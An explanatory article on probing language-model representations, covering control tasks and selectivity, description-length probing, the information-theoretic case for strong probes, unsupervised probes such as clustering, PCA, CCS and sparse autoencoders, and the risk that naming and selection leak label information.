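# Unsupervised probes of neural network representations: what they show without labels, and why they do not show causal role

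## Probes and the two doubts about them

A probe reads information from the internal activations of a neural network. Researchers use probes to find out, for instance, whether a language model trained only to predict text also encodes which words are nouns, which word is the subject of a verb, or whether a statement is true. Most probes are supervised, meaning that a researcher labels examples with the property of interest and trains a small second model to predict the labels from the activations. An unsupervised probe uses no labels and looks for groupings, directions or other structure in the activations. The difference matters because a supervised probe's good score may come mostly from what it learned from its labels, not from what the network encodes. Neither kind of probe, on its own, shows that the network uses what the probe finds.

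### The set-up

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. It turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each computing new vectors from those of the layer below. The vector for a token at a given layer is its activation, or representation, at that layer. Above the lowest layer, the vector also depends on the surrounding tokens, so the same word has different activations in different sentences. The literature also relies heavily on the distinction between a word type, which is the word as an entry in the vocabulary, and a word token, which is a single occurrence of it in a text.

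*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, gives a notation that covers nearly every case. The network is a function f that maps an input x to an output, and its activation at layer l is f_l(x). The probe is a second function, g, that maps f_l(x) to a predicted value of some property z.

Part-of-speech tagging is the standard example. The property z is a word's grammatical category, which often depends on context. For example, "blind" is an adjective in "love is blind" and a verb in "greed can blind love". The researcher keeps the weights of f fixed, runs hand-tagged sentences through it, and collects each word's activation at layer l. The researcher then trains g to predict the tags from these activations and scores it on sentences not used in training. The simplest common choice for g is a linear probe, which multiplies the activation by a matrix to get a score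 for each tag, adds a constant to each score, and picks the tag with the highest result. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds one or more layers of nonlinear units between the activation and the scores, so it can learn more complicated rules.

If g scores well, researchers usually conclude that f encodes parts of speech. But Belinkov points out that the score also depends on the probe, the data that trained the probe and the data that trained the network, none of which the researcher wants to learn about.

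### What a good score may owe to the probe

If different sentences always produce different activations, the activations lose no information about the sentence, and some function can recover the words from them. A flexible enough probe, given enough labelled examples, can approximate that function and do the tagging itself. It could do the same with any other lossless encoding, including one from a network with random weights. A powerful probe on f_l(x) can therefore be much like a tagger trained on raw text, whose accuracy doesn't show that the text contained the tags. A probe can also score well with hardly any grammar by identifying each word type and learning its usual tag, since most words nearly always take the same tag. A probe with this much freedom is overpowered, and its score provides little evidence about the network.

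Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure the problem. They took the tagging task, with its 45 tags, and built a twin of it that only memory can solve. For each word type in the vocabulary they drew one tag at random, in proportion to how often the tags occur in the real data, and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word regardless of context. If the draw makes "the" a past-tense verb, it is a past-tense verb everywhere. No linguistic regularity in the activations can help with such a task. The probe has to identify each word and recall its arbitrary tag, and on words absent from the training data it can only guess. The probe's score on this control task then goes into a simple formula:

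Selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang ran the comparison on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model, with about 40,000 tagged English sentences for training. The lower half of the table gives results for the same probes, each with a ten-dimensional bottleneck.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
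| MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer, 10 dimensions | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| MLP, two hidden layers, 10 dimensions | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

The probes score almost the same on the real tags. On the random tags, the MLP with one hidden layer reaches 92.8 per cent, so it could have achieved most of its score on the real tags by memorizing. Selectivity measures what a probe could have done by memorization alone, not how it reached its answers on the real task. The linear probe can also memorize, since it recovers 71.2 per cent of the random tags, far more than guessing among 45 options would give.

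Hewitt and Liang also tested probes on a harder task, identifying each word's grammatical parent in the sentence. As before, they built the control by random draw, this time assigning each word type to always attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word. The MLP with one hidden layer scored 92.3 on the real task and 93.0 on the control, so its selectivity was negative, a worse result than on the easier task.

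This problem also affects comparisons between representations. Hewitt and Liang included an untrained baseline, a network with random weights on top of ELMo's word embeddings (the vectors that represent words before any context is added). An MLP probe tagged parts of speech with 97.1 per cent accuracy from this network, 97.3 from ELMo's first layer and 97.0 from its second. The selectivities were 1.6, 4.5 and 8.8 respectively. They suggest that word identity is easy to recover from the untrained network and harder to recover from the second layer, so the probe on the second layer had to rely on something else. Accuracy alone would suggest that the second layer learned nothing about parts of speech in training.

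Control tasks suit properties of single words, but Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to build one for a property of a whole sentence. Recent work still uses them. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) assigns random labels by word type and reports selectivity, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), puts control-task baselines first in its list of standards for probing studies.

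### Three answers that keep the labels

The obvious remedy is a weaker probe. Hewitt and Liang found that the ten-dimensional bottleneck barely reduced tagging accuracy, while dropout, the most popular way of restraining a probe (it switches off units at random during training), often failed to help. However, on the grammatical-parent task the MLPs remained the most accurate probes even after tuning for selectivity, which suggests that ELMo encodes some information about sentence structure that linear probes miss.

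Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, kept the same probe but changed how it is evaluated. They imagine Alice, who has the activations and the labels, and Bob, who has only the activations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives label y the probability p(y|x) when the activation is x, she can send all the labels in −Σ log₂ p(y|x) bits, which is also the probe's training loss. But Bob does not have the trained probe, so Alice needs additional bits to convey it, and the total number of bits is the description length. A probe that stores an arbitrary tag for every word type may be very accurate but still take many bits to convey.

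Two codes can be used to measure the description length. The variational code includes the probe's weights directly. Alice and Bob agree beforehand on a probability distribution α over the weights, and training produces a distribution β. The description length is the divergence of β from α, KL(β‖α), plus the expected number of bits needed to send the labels. Weights that can be imprecise without hurting the probe's predictions add few bits. The online code sends no weights. Alice sends the first 0.1 per cent of the labels uncompressed, both train the same probe on them, and she uses that probe to compress the next batch. They then retrain on everything sent so far and repeat, roughly doubling the data at each step, until Bob has all the labels. Later batches take few bits if the probe can learn the rule from a few examples, but many if it must see each word in training before it can label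 it.

Voita and Titov compared accuracy with code length on ELMo, using the real and random tags of Hewitt and Liang and an MLP probe with two hidden layers and poor selectivity. On the first layer, accuracy was 97.5 per cent for the real tags and 91.9 for the random ones, while the variational code took 85 and 470 kilobits. On the embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3 per cent against 93.7), yet the code for them was longer (267 kilobits against 163). Of the ten probe designs tested on that layer, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but none gave them a shorter code. The variational method also prunes units the probe doesn't need. On ELMo's first layer, it cut the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, and to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

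Description length also separates trained from untrained networks better than accuracy does. On a larger tagging corpus, probe accuracy was 97.8% for the trained first layer and 95.7% for the same layer with random weights, but the random-weight layer needed a code almost a third longer. Description length still depends on the choice of probe and labelled data, and it gives a degree where many researchers would like a yes or no. Even so, it is more useful to ask how much work it takes to extract a property than whether a probe can extract it at all. The measure remains in use, for example in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025).

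Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, reach a similar trade-off using Bayesian methods. They score a representation and a type of probe together by the probability the pair assigns to the observed labels, averaged over the probe's possible settings. A probe that is too simple cannot produce the labels, and one that is too flexible spreads its probability over many other labellings, so both score low. Over 28 tasks, they never found a random representation that scored higher than a trained one. They also found that linear probes can overfit and that nonlinear probes are sometimes the better choice, so a probe should not be assumed safe because it is linear.

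### The case for the strongest probe

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) reject the premise that probes should be simple. They argue that if probing is meant to measure how much information the activations hold about a property, the researcher should use the most powerful probe available.

Their argument is short. Let T be the tag of a word and R its activation. The information that R holds about T is the mutual information:

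I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag before anyone sees the activation, and H(T|R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute H(T|R) directly, because that would take the true probabilities. But a probe q has a measurable loss, H_q(T|R), which in expectation can never be smaller than H(T|R). It follows that:

I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R)

Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the information in the representation. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so deliberately weakening the probe makes the estimate worse. Hewitt and Liang asked whether a high score means that the representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a "false dichotomy" because the two are equivalent in terms of information.

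Processing a sentence cannot add information about T. It loses none if the network gives every word in every sentence its own distinct activation, which is practically certain. So the activations of BERT, a widely studied language model released soon after ELMo, hold exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself, and so do those of any other network that keeps its inputs distinct. A perfect probe would therefore measure a fact about language and nothing about BERT. Pimentel and colleagues accept this consequence of their argument and conclude that probing should instead study ease of extraction, which they do not try to define.

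Their measurements fit the argument. In English, the uncertainty about a word's tag starts at 3.61 bits. Their best probe on a multilingual BERT reduces it to 0.23 bits, and a probe on fastText, which assigns each word type one fixed vector regardless of context, reduces it to 0.39. BERT did better than fastText in only five of eleven languages. In several others, including Basque and Turkish, it did slightly worse. According to the theory, this can't happen with perfect probes, and Pimentel and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of training real probes on finite data.

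They also object to control tasks themselves. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so maximising selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though memory is a large part of knowing a language. Instead of random labels, they propose a control function, which removes information from the activation (everything but the word type, for example) to show how much the removed information contributed. This disagreement turned out to be smaller than it looked, because Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, showed that altering the labels and altering the representations are equivalent controls if the alteration is random.

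Pimentel and colleagues are right that a probe's power is no fault when the question is how much information a representation contains, but their own theorem answers that question without an experiment. Researchers usually want to know what training has made easy for a simple probe to extract from the activations, and a probe that does complex processing of its own spoils that measurement. The choice of probe is still debated. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) repeats the point that a restricted probe may miss information that is present but hard to extract, and it does not settle on one design.

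### Information that nothing uses

The other doubt applies even to a flawless probe. The probe g is trained after the network f, and it reads f's activations without affecting f's output. A good score therefore establishes a correlation between f_l(x) and z, but leaves open whether f uses z in its later computation. Barez and colleagues note that activations can carry "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Experiments have also found networks encoding properties that made no difference to their task. Selectivity and description length do not address this doubt, because they measure the relation between the activations and the labels, which would be the same even if no layer above l used the property.

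To find out whether the network uses a property, a researcher has to intervene, that is, change an activation during a run and measure the change in the output. Three kinds of intervention recur in this field:

- In deletion, the researcher removes the part of an activation h that lies along the probe's direction w, leaving h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w, and checks whether performance falls.
- In replacement, or patching, the researcher copies part of the activation from a run on one input into a run on another and checks whether the output shifts to match.
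- In addition, or steering, the researcher adds a chosen vector, scaled up or down, to the activation and checks whether the output moves in the expected direction.

### Probing without labels

All the answers to the first doubt, from weaker probes to description length, accept that the probe learns from labels and try to limit or measure what it learns. They also require the researcher to choose a property in advance and find data annotated for it, so the probe can only test an existing expectation. Belinkov counts this restriction among the method's basic shortcomings.

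An unsupervised probe is a procedure that finds structure in activations without fitting to labels for the property of interest. The structure may be a set of clusters, a direction, a tree or a long list of features. Researchers may still use labels afterwards to name what the probe found, for example by matching one cluster to proper nouns and another to verbs. A parameter-free probe is not necessarily unsupervised, because it has no trained parameters of its own but may still use labels, for instance to choose which layer to read. Usage varies between papers. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) applies the word "unsupervised" to a probe trained on synthetic data, to distinguish it from one trained on an established benchmark. If the synthetic examples are labeled for the property and the probe is trained on those labels, it is supervised in the sense defined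 here.

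## Why a probe fitted without labels has less room to memorise

An unsupervised probe sees no labels while it is being fitted, so it cannot memorise them at that stage. This argument is strong, but it covers only the fitting. Researchers usually use labels afterwards to name the clusters or pick the best of several runs, which brings back some of the doubt about memorisation.

### The argument step by step

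The first premise is that a classifier can memorise random training labels only if its parameters hold information about them, as Harutyunyan, Reing and colleagues (2020) point out in *Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights*. They measure this information as I(w; y | x), the mutual information between the fitted weights w and the training labels y given the inputs x, and prove that it limits how many random labels the classifier can get right. In their example, each label in a set of handwritten digits has an 80 per cent chance of being a random wrong digit. If the weights hold no label information, the classifier will get at least 80 per cent of its training labels wrong on average. With one bit of label information per image, the error rate can fall as far as 40.5 per cent.

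Ordinary training pushes a supervised probe towards this kind of storage. The expected value of the usual classification loss splits into three parts:

expected loss = H(y|x) − I(w; y|x) + KL

H(y|x) is the uncertainty about the labels that remains once the inputs are known, and KL is the average divergence between the true label probabilities and the predicted ones. The stored label information is subtracted in the loss, so memorising lowers the loss whenever the inputs do not fully determine the labels. Harutyunyan and colleagues found that dropout and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) did not stop a network from memorising wrong labels, which fits what Hewitt and Liang found when they tried dropout on probes.

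The second premise is that fitting a probe without labels gives it no information about the labels beyond what the activations contain. The probe's parameters depend only on the activations and a random seed, so the mutual information between parameters and labels given the activations, I(w; y|x), is zero, however many parameters the probe has.

In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) measured a closely related quantity, the information that a classifier's predictions carry about noisy labels beyond what the true class explains. In theory, this is zero for any predictor that does not depend on the particular noise drawn. Across 89 training runs on handwritten digits, it rose on the training set as the networks memorised wrong labels, but stayed near zero on held-out images, whose noisy labels were drawn after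 training. These were small supervised networks with artificial noise, but they were trained without the held-out labels, just as an unsupervised probe is fitted without any labels.

If clusters of activations fitted without labels match parts of speech, the match comes from the activations, apart from whatever the naming step adds. Belinkov makes a similar point about methods that learn no new parameters, among which he counts clustering: they avoid "some of the issues about what the probe learns". He adds that the complexity of the parsing algorithm might also matter. Some of these methods score every pair of words in a sentence and pass the scores to an algorithm such as Chu-Liu/Edmonds, which returns the highest-scoring tree. Because the algorithm returns a tree even for random scores, only the tree's match with a linguist's tree can count as evidence.

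### No labels, no trained parameters, no human choice

People often treat these as one property, but a method can have any of them without the others.

*Deep Clustering of Text Representations for Supervision-free Probing of Syntax* (Gupta, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes a probe that uses no labels but has many trained parameters. A small network compresses BERT activations from 768 numbers to 75, and is trained together with the cluster centres. The compressing layer alone has about 57,600 weights, but none of them can hold a memorised tag, because no tags were used in the fitting. The weights can still distort the activations. When Gupta and colleagues trained on the clustering objective alone, the network easily collapsed every word into one cluster, so they added a second objective, rebuilding the original activations, to prevent this.

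Labels can affect the result even when a readout has no parameters to store them. For example, a researcher might compute a tree from the distances between activations at each layer, then pick the layer whose trees best match hand-drawn ones.

"Supervision-free" describes only how Gupta and colleagues fitted their probe, not their whole study. They set the number of clusters to the number of tags in the annotation scheme. For their second task, labelling phrases as noun phrases, verb phrases and so on, they took the phrase boundaries from hand-annotated trees. They chose their settings on English text with 45 tags, then kept them for the other languages and tasks. All of this is normal practice, and they report it openly.

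The table lists where the main families of methods use labels or depend on choices. Principal components are the directions along which activations vary most. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that sum to one. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large set of features and rebuilds each activation from a few of them.

| Method | Inputs | Fit | Selection among fits | Naming | Scoring |
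|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised probe | Labelled examples | Labels | Usually by labels | None needed | Labels |
| Clustering | Sometimes hand-marked phrases | Number of clusters, often copied from the labels | Layer and settings, often by labels | Majority label in each cluster | Labels |
| Principal components | Choice of texts | Assumes that large variation matters | Component, often by correlation with labels | Meaning of each end | Labels |
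| Trees from distances or attention | Choice of sentences | Nothing trained; the algorithm imposes a tree | Layer, often by labels | None for unlabelled trees | Hand-drawn trees |
| Similarity analysis | Choice of items | Nothing trained; a chosen distance measure | Layer, often by labels | None | Distances based on labels |
| CCS | Statements paired with negations | Assumes consistency | Restarts by its own loss; layer sometimes by labels | One bit: which end is "true" | Labels |
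| SAE | Choice of texts | Assumes sparsity; number of features | Rebuilding error and sparsity, sometimes labels | A description for every feature | Varies |

*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* trains a grammar probe without human annotation, but the probe still learns from labels. The training data are 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books, labelled grammatical, and a copy of each damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, labelled ungrammatical. A language model used as a judge classified about 94 per cent of a sample of the damaged sentences as ungrammatical. Because damaging a sentence creates its label, the probe has as much room to memorise as any supervised linear probe. However, it is scored on benchmarks that linguists compiled, where the errors are rarely simple insertions or shuffles, so labels memorised from the training sentences would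 be of little use.

### How much naming and selection can add

In an invented example, with figures calculated rather than measured, 1,000 word types each get a random binary label, as in a control task. A clustering method splits the types into equal-sized clusters without using the labels. Each cluster is then named by the majority label of its members, and the names are scored on the same 1,000 types. Since the labels are random, any accuracy above 50 per cent comes from the naming.

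For a cluster with an even number n of types, the expected accuracy is

1/2 + C(n, n/2) / 2ⁿ⁺¹

where C(n, n/2) is the number of ways of choosing half the members. With ten types per cluster, C(10, 5) is 252 and the result is 1/2 + 252/2048, or 62.3 per cent.

Giving a cluster a binary label takes one bit, so labelling k clusters uses at most k bits of label information. The theorem of Harutyunyan and colleagues then limits accuracy by requiring the error rate r to satisfy H(r) ≥ 1 − k/1000, where H(r) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability r. The last column shows the resulting maximum accuracy, which applies to any method that uses the same number of bits.

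| Clusters | Types per cluster | Expected accuracy (%) | Ceiling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 51.8 | 52.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 62.3 | 68.4 |
| 500 | 2 | 75.0 | 89.0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

Naming two clusters adds almost no label information, but naming 1,000 clusters, one per item, creates a lookup table, and the "unsupervised" probe has then memorised every label. The risk of memorising depends on the ratio of named units to the distinct items they cover. This risk is low for Gupta and colleagues. Choosing one of 45 tags for each of 45 clusters takes at most about 250 bits, and their corpus has roughly a million tagged words, so the naming step can't explain their accuracy of 77.6 per cent. The risk is higher for a sparse autoencoder with tens of thousands of features, each named after the few examples that activate it most.

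Naming the clusters using some word types and testing those names on others prevents memorised words from raising the score. With random labels, the expected accuracy is then 50 per cent, however many clusters there are. Testing on new sentences that contain the same words would not be enough, because a name learned from a word in one sentence still gives the right label for that word in another.

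Using labels to select a fit adds less information than naming does, but it is harder for readers to detect. If a researcher runs M fits and uses the labels to pick the best, the choice has M possible outcomes, so it adds at most log₂(M) bits of information about the labels. Choosing among twelve layers with ten settings each adds at most just under seven bits. Picking the best of 1,000 two-cluster fits adds at most about ten bits, and raises the ceiling in the example from 52.6 to 56.4 per cent.

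Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, prove a general version of this for an analyst who considers m analyses and reports one of them after seeing the data. The expected error from the choice is at most

σ √(2 I(T; φ))

where σ describes how much each result varies from one data set to another, and I(T; φ) is the mutual information between the choice T and the set of results φ. If the analyst always reports the largest of m independent and equally noisy results, this information is log m. If the analyst settles the choice in advance, or makes it on separate data, it is zero, and so is the bias. The bound grows slowly with m, so a handful of layers does little harm. But it also applies to analyses that the researcher would have reported had they come out better, and papers rarely count those.

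### Structure that training did not create

If naming and selection do not inflate the agreement with the labels, that agreement comes from the activations. But the activations are computed from text, which has structure of its own. Gupta and colleagues report that Brown clustering, a 1992 method that groups words by their neighbouring words and uses no neural network, scores 65.6 per cent on their 45-tag task. Plain k-means clustering of activations from multilingual BERT scores 72.4 per cent, so most of that score can be reached without a network's activations. Two systems built for the task without BERT score slightly above 80 per cent.

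A network with random weights is a more direct comparison. Its activations still carry information about the words in the sentence, so they can preserve clusters and directions already present in the text. The untrained-model baseline therefore uses the same probe, with the same naming and scoring, on the same architecture with random weights. Only the difference between the trained and untrained networks' scores can be attributed to training.

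*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that this comparison should be routine. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and, using a standard analysis, found apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions. The paper gives an equivalent for language models by running 300 film-review sentences through a BERT with random weights and computing the principal components of the activations at each layer. Some components correlate with whether the review was positive, at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. A simple supervised probe on the same activations also does better than chance.

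These two findings have different causes. The principal-component result is a selection effect, because the labels were used to choose which components to highlight, although not to compute them. About one in twenty tests will pass a 5 per cent threshold by luck, and the paper acknowledges that a standard correction for multiple tests removes the result. Such a correction doesn't help when an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network. Detecting that problem requires a comparison with a random network. For probing, the paper finds that a formal test against randomised networks eliminates some false discoveries and makes many of the remaining effects much smaller. Sparse autoencoders need the same check because they also find features that look interpretable in random networks.

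"Untrained" can mean several things, and the choice determines what the comparison tests. If the researcher randomises every weight, the difference between the trained and untrained networks includes everything the network learned. If the trained word embeddings stay in place, as in Hewitt and Liang's baseline for ELMo, the difference covers only what the layers above them add. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests re-randomising one block of layers at a time, or using checkpoints from partway through training. Readers need to know which weights a study randomised to interpret its "untrained baseline".

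### A low score is weak evidence of absence

A supervised probe can learn to detect a property in whatever form the network encodes it, within the limits of the probe's design. An unsupervised probe finds the structure that best fits its assumptions, so it may miss a property that the network clearly encodes.

Gupta and colleagues used a clustering method to label phrases from their activations in multilingual BERT. The method labelled 49.8 per cent of phrases correctly when they averaged the activations of each phrase's words, and 79.6 per cent when they joined the activations of the first and last words instead. They suspect that averaging loses the word order. Someone who had tried only the average might have concluded that multilingual BERT encodes little about phrase types.

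Their comparison of layers also shows that lower clustering accuracy does not mean the information is gone. On English BERT, part-of-speech accuracy from clustering falls from 73.9 per cent at layer 6 to 61.5 at layer 11, while a supervised probe still does well in the higher layers. The tags can still be recovered there, but they are no longer what separates the activations into groups.

### Assumptions in place of labels

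Without labels, a method needs some other basis for choosing which structure to find. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the data alone are not enough. The paper is about disentanglement, which means recovering the separate factors behind a set of observations, such as the position, size and colour of an object in an image, and representing each with its own number.

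For example, two independent factors that both follow the standard normal distribution form a round cloud when plotted against each other. Rotating the cloud by 45 degrees leaves it looking the same, but each new axis is now an equal mixture of the two factors. It is therefore impossible to tell from the cloud alone which pair of axes matches the original factors.

The theorem extends this to any set of two or more independent factors z with a probability density. There are infinitely many one-to-one functions f such that f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, while every component of f(z) depends on every component of z almost everywhere. Such a function can convert each factor to a normal variable, rotate the result, and convert back. For any process that generates observations from z, an equivalent process generates the same observations from f(z). A method that has only the observations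 cannot distinguish the two processes, and a representation that separates the factors of one must mix those of the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a shorter follow-up, stresses that the result holds even with infinite data, whereas with enough labelled examples a method as simple as copying the label of the nearest neighbours will recover the factors.

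Every unsupervised probe therefore has to assume something about which directions matter, because the activations alone do not determine one correct set of axes. It may assume that the important directions are those with the most variation, that only a few features are active at a time, or that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. The assumption can be wrong, or it can leave too many directions that fit, and critics have raised both objections to CCS.

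Unsupervised probing may still work despite the theorem, which concerns arbitrary data. Locatello and colleagues note that real data may have structure that suitable assumptions can exploit. Sometimes a modest assumption is enough. An older result shows that independent factors can be recovered if they are not normally distributed and the observations are a linear mixture of them. Some uses of a probe also don't require recovering every factor, such as checking whether any cluster matches the proper nouns.

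The theorem also does not weaken the capacity argument. An assumption like sparsity is the same for every word and contains no information about which word has which tag. If a researcher fixes the assumption beforehand and the resulting clusters match the tags, the match is evidence that the assumption suits the network. If the researcher instead tries different assumptions until the clusters match, the tags are being used to select among M fits, which adds at most log₂(M) bits of information about them.

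The experiments of Locatello and colleagues suggest how strong that temptation is. They trained more than 12,000 models with six disentanglement methods on seven image data sets, using 50 random seeds for each combination of settings. On average, the choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variation in disentanglement scores, and method and main setting together explained 59 per cent. The random seed accounted for the rest. No label-free measure, such as how well a model rebuilt its input, reliably identified the good runs. Settings borrowed from another data set where labels were available did little better, matching or beating a randomly chosen model in 59.3 per cent of trials, compared with 80.7 per cent when the settings came from the same data set.

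If the same is true of probes on language models, researchers will often need labels to tell a good run from a bad one, and a single published score may be the best of many. Reporting the average and spread over all runs avoids this problem. Gupta and colleagues do this for their main tagging result, which averages ten random runs. They used the last training step of each run because they had no labels to help them choose a better step.

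## Clusters and principal components

Clustering assumes that activations close together share some property. Principal component analysis (PCA) assumes that the directions along which activations vary most are the ones worth examining. Both techniques are much older than language models and easy to run, so most of the difficulty is in preparing the activations and interpreting the results.

### From activations to a score

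As for a supervised probe, the researcher first collects an activation for every word, either from one layer or averaged over several. If the network splits a word into pieces, the researcher usually averages the pieces' activations. PCA then requires centring, or subtracting the mean activation from each one. Many researchers also reduce the number of dimensions before clustering, because distances across hundreds of dimensions include many differences unrelated to the property of interest.

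The most common clustering method, k-means, takes a number of clusters K and looks for the K centres that make this sum as small as possible:

Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − μ_c(i)‖²

Here hᵢ is an activation and μ_c(i) is the centre of its cluster. The algorithm starts with K guessed centres, assigns each activation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its members, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Different starting guesses can give different clusters, and the solution can be poor. Hierarchical clustering starts with every activation in its own cluster and repeatedly merges pairs of clusters. Under Ward's criterion, it merges the pair whose merger adds least to the k-means sum. The merges form a tree, which the researcher cuts at the level that leaves K clusters.

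PCA looks for the direction v, of length one, along which the centred activations have the greatest variance:

(1/n) Σᵢ (v · (hᵢ − h̄))²

Here h̄ is the mean activation. Each later component maximises the same quantity among the directions at right angles to the earlier ones. A component gives every activation a score, but researchers still have to work out what the score measures.

Both formulas add up squares, so whatever produces the largest differences between activations will dominate the result. In language models, this is often the identity of the word. Michael, Botha and Tenney note in *Asking without Telling* (2020) that clusters tend to follow lexical features and word senses, so they miss much of the grammar that a network may also encode.

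Researchers most often score clusters against a list of tags with many-to-one accuracy, the share of words whose tag matches the majority tag of their cluster. Several clusters may have the same majority tag, so the score never falls when a cluster splits, and it can't be lower than the share of the most common tag. One-to-one accuracy is stricter because each tag can be assigned to only one cluster.

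V-measure combines two quantities, where T is a word's tag, C is its cluster and H is entropy:

homogeneity = 1 − H(T|C) / H(T)

completeness = 1 − H(C|T) / H(C)

V = 2 × homogeneity × completeness / (homogeneity + completeness)

Homogeneity is high if each cluster contains a single tag, and completeness is high if each tag stays in a single cluster. Suppose half the words in a corpus are nouns and half are verbs, and a method produces ten equal clusters, five containing only nouns and five only verbs. Many-to-one accuracy is 100 per cent and homogeneity is 1, but completeness is 0.30, so V-measure is 0.46.

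### Learning a space that suits clustering

Gupta and colleagues found that plain k-means did not work well on BERT's activations, and they suspect the number of dimensions. A word's part of speech affects only some of the 768 numbers, while its topic, spelling and neighbours affect others, and k-means gives all of these differences equal weight. Their compressing network and cluster centres train together in five steps:

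1. They first train the compressing network without any clusters, as part of an autoencoder, which rebuilds each activation from its 75 compressed numbers.
2. They run k-means on the compressed activations zᵢ to get starting centres μⱼ.
3. They give each word a degree of membership qᵢⱼ in every cluster, proportional to 1 / (1 + ‖zᵢ − μⱼ‖²).
4. They compute a sharper target pᵢⱼ, proportional to qᵢⱼ² divided by the total membership of cluster j. Squaring favours the clusters to which a word already mostly belongs, and the division stops large clusters from absorbing everything.
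5. They adjust the compressing network and the centres to reduce the divergence KL(p‖q) plus five times the rebuilding error, then recompute the memberships and repeat.

For instance, a word split 60–40 between two clusters of equal size gets a target of about 69–31. The method thus trains on a more extreme version of its own assignments, which makes existing groups tighter but does not show whether a group corresponds to a part of speech or to something else.

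The table gives their results on English newspaper text with 45 tags, using activations from multilingual BERT.

| Method | Many-to-one (%) | V-measure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| k-means on the activations | 72.4 | not reported |
| Autoencoder, then clustering | 75.3 | 69.9 |
| Joint compression and clustering | 77.6 | 72.5 |
| Joint, with added spelling features | 79.5 | 73.9 |

Compression alone accounts for more than half of the gain over k-means. The joint method also separates singular from plural nouns better than k-means, but it confuses the finer verb categories. With a coarser set of 12 tags, it averaged 75.7 per cent over ten languages, compared with 71.4 for the best earlier system. Clusters learned from English alone and applied to all ten languages averaged 73.9 per cent, and for French they did better than clusters learned from French. This suggests multilingual BERT places the same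 parts of speech in similar regions for different languages.

Phrase-labelling accuracy was 79.6 per cent, but V-measure was only 44.5. Much of the accuracy may come from common phrase types, since several clusters can share one frequent label. The clustering method mattered less than the phrase representation. With averaged word activations, k-means came within about a point of the joint method. With the first and last words' activations concatenated instead, even the autoencoder without joint training reached 76.6 per cent.

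### What clustering gains from higher layers

Gupta and colleagues also compared their probe with a supervised one by adding BERT's layers one at a time, from the bottom up, and recording how much each addition improved the score. If Δ(l) is the improvement from layer l, the expected layer is

Σ l · Δ(l) / Σ Δ(l)

The expected layer, which is higher when improvements come later, was higher for the unsupervised probe than for the supervised one on both tasks and for both versions of BERT. A likely reason is that a supervised probe can pick out the tags as soon as they are recoverable, and the first layer already contains most of the information it uses. Clustering improves only as the tags come to dominate the distances between words.

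The "higher layers" here are middle layers, not the top ones. For multilingual BERT, the part-of-speech score rises from 69.6 per cent with the embedding layer alone to 77.9 per cent with all layers up to layer 8, then stays roughly level. The expected layer calculated from these scores is about 5.4, compared with about 4.0 for English BERT. When each layer of multilingual BERT is used alone, layer 5 scores highest, at 79.2 per cent, and layer 12 reaches only 71.9 per cent.

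These figures are also noisy. The standard deviations of the cumulative scores for multilingual BERT range from 0.9 to 2.8 points, and most changes in score from one layer to the next are smaller than that. Gupta and colleagues describe the layer scores as "oracle" results, which presumably means they used the labels to choose the best point in training. They did not do this for their main tagging result.

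### Clusters without a list of tags

Scoring clusters against existing tags can reveal only the distinctions those tags make. With part-of-speech tags, for example, a cluster of baseball players' names counts only as proper nouns. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) formed the clusters first and then asked people what they were. They started with 250,000 news sentences, about five million words, but kept only roughly 210,000 word occurrences because Ward's hierarchical clustering method needs memory that grows with the square of the number of points, about 400 gigabytes for 200,000 of them. They then cut the resulting tree into 1,000 clusters for each layer.

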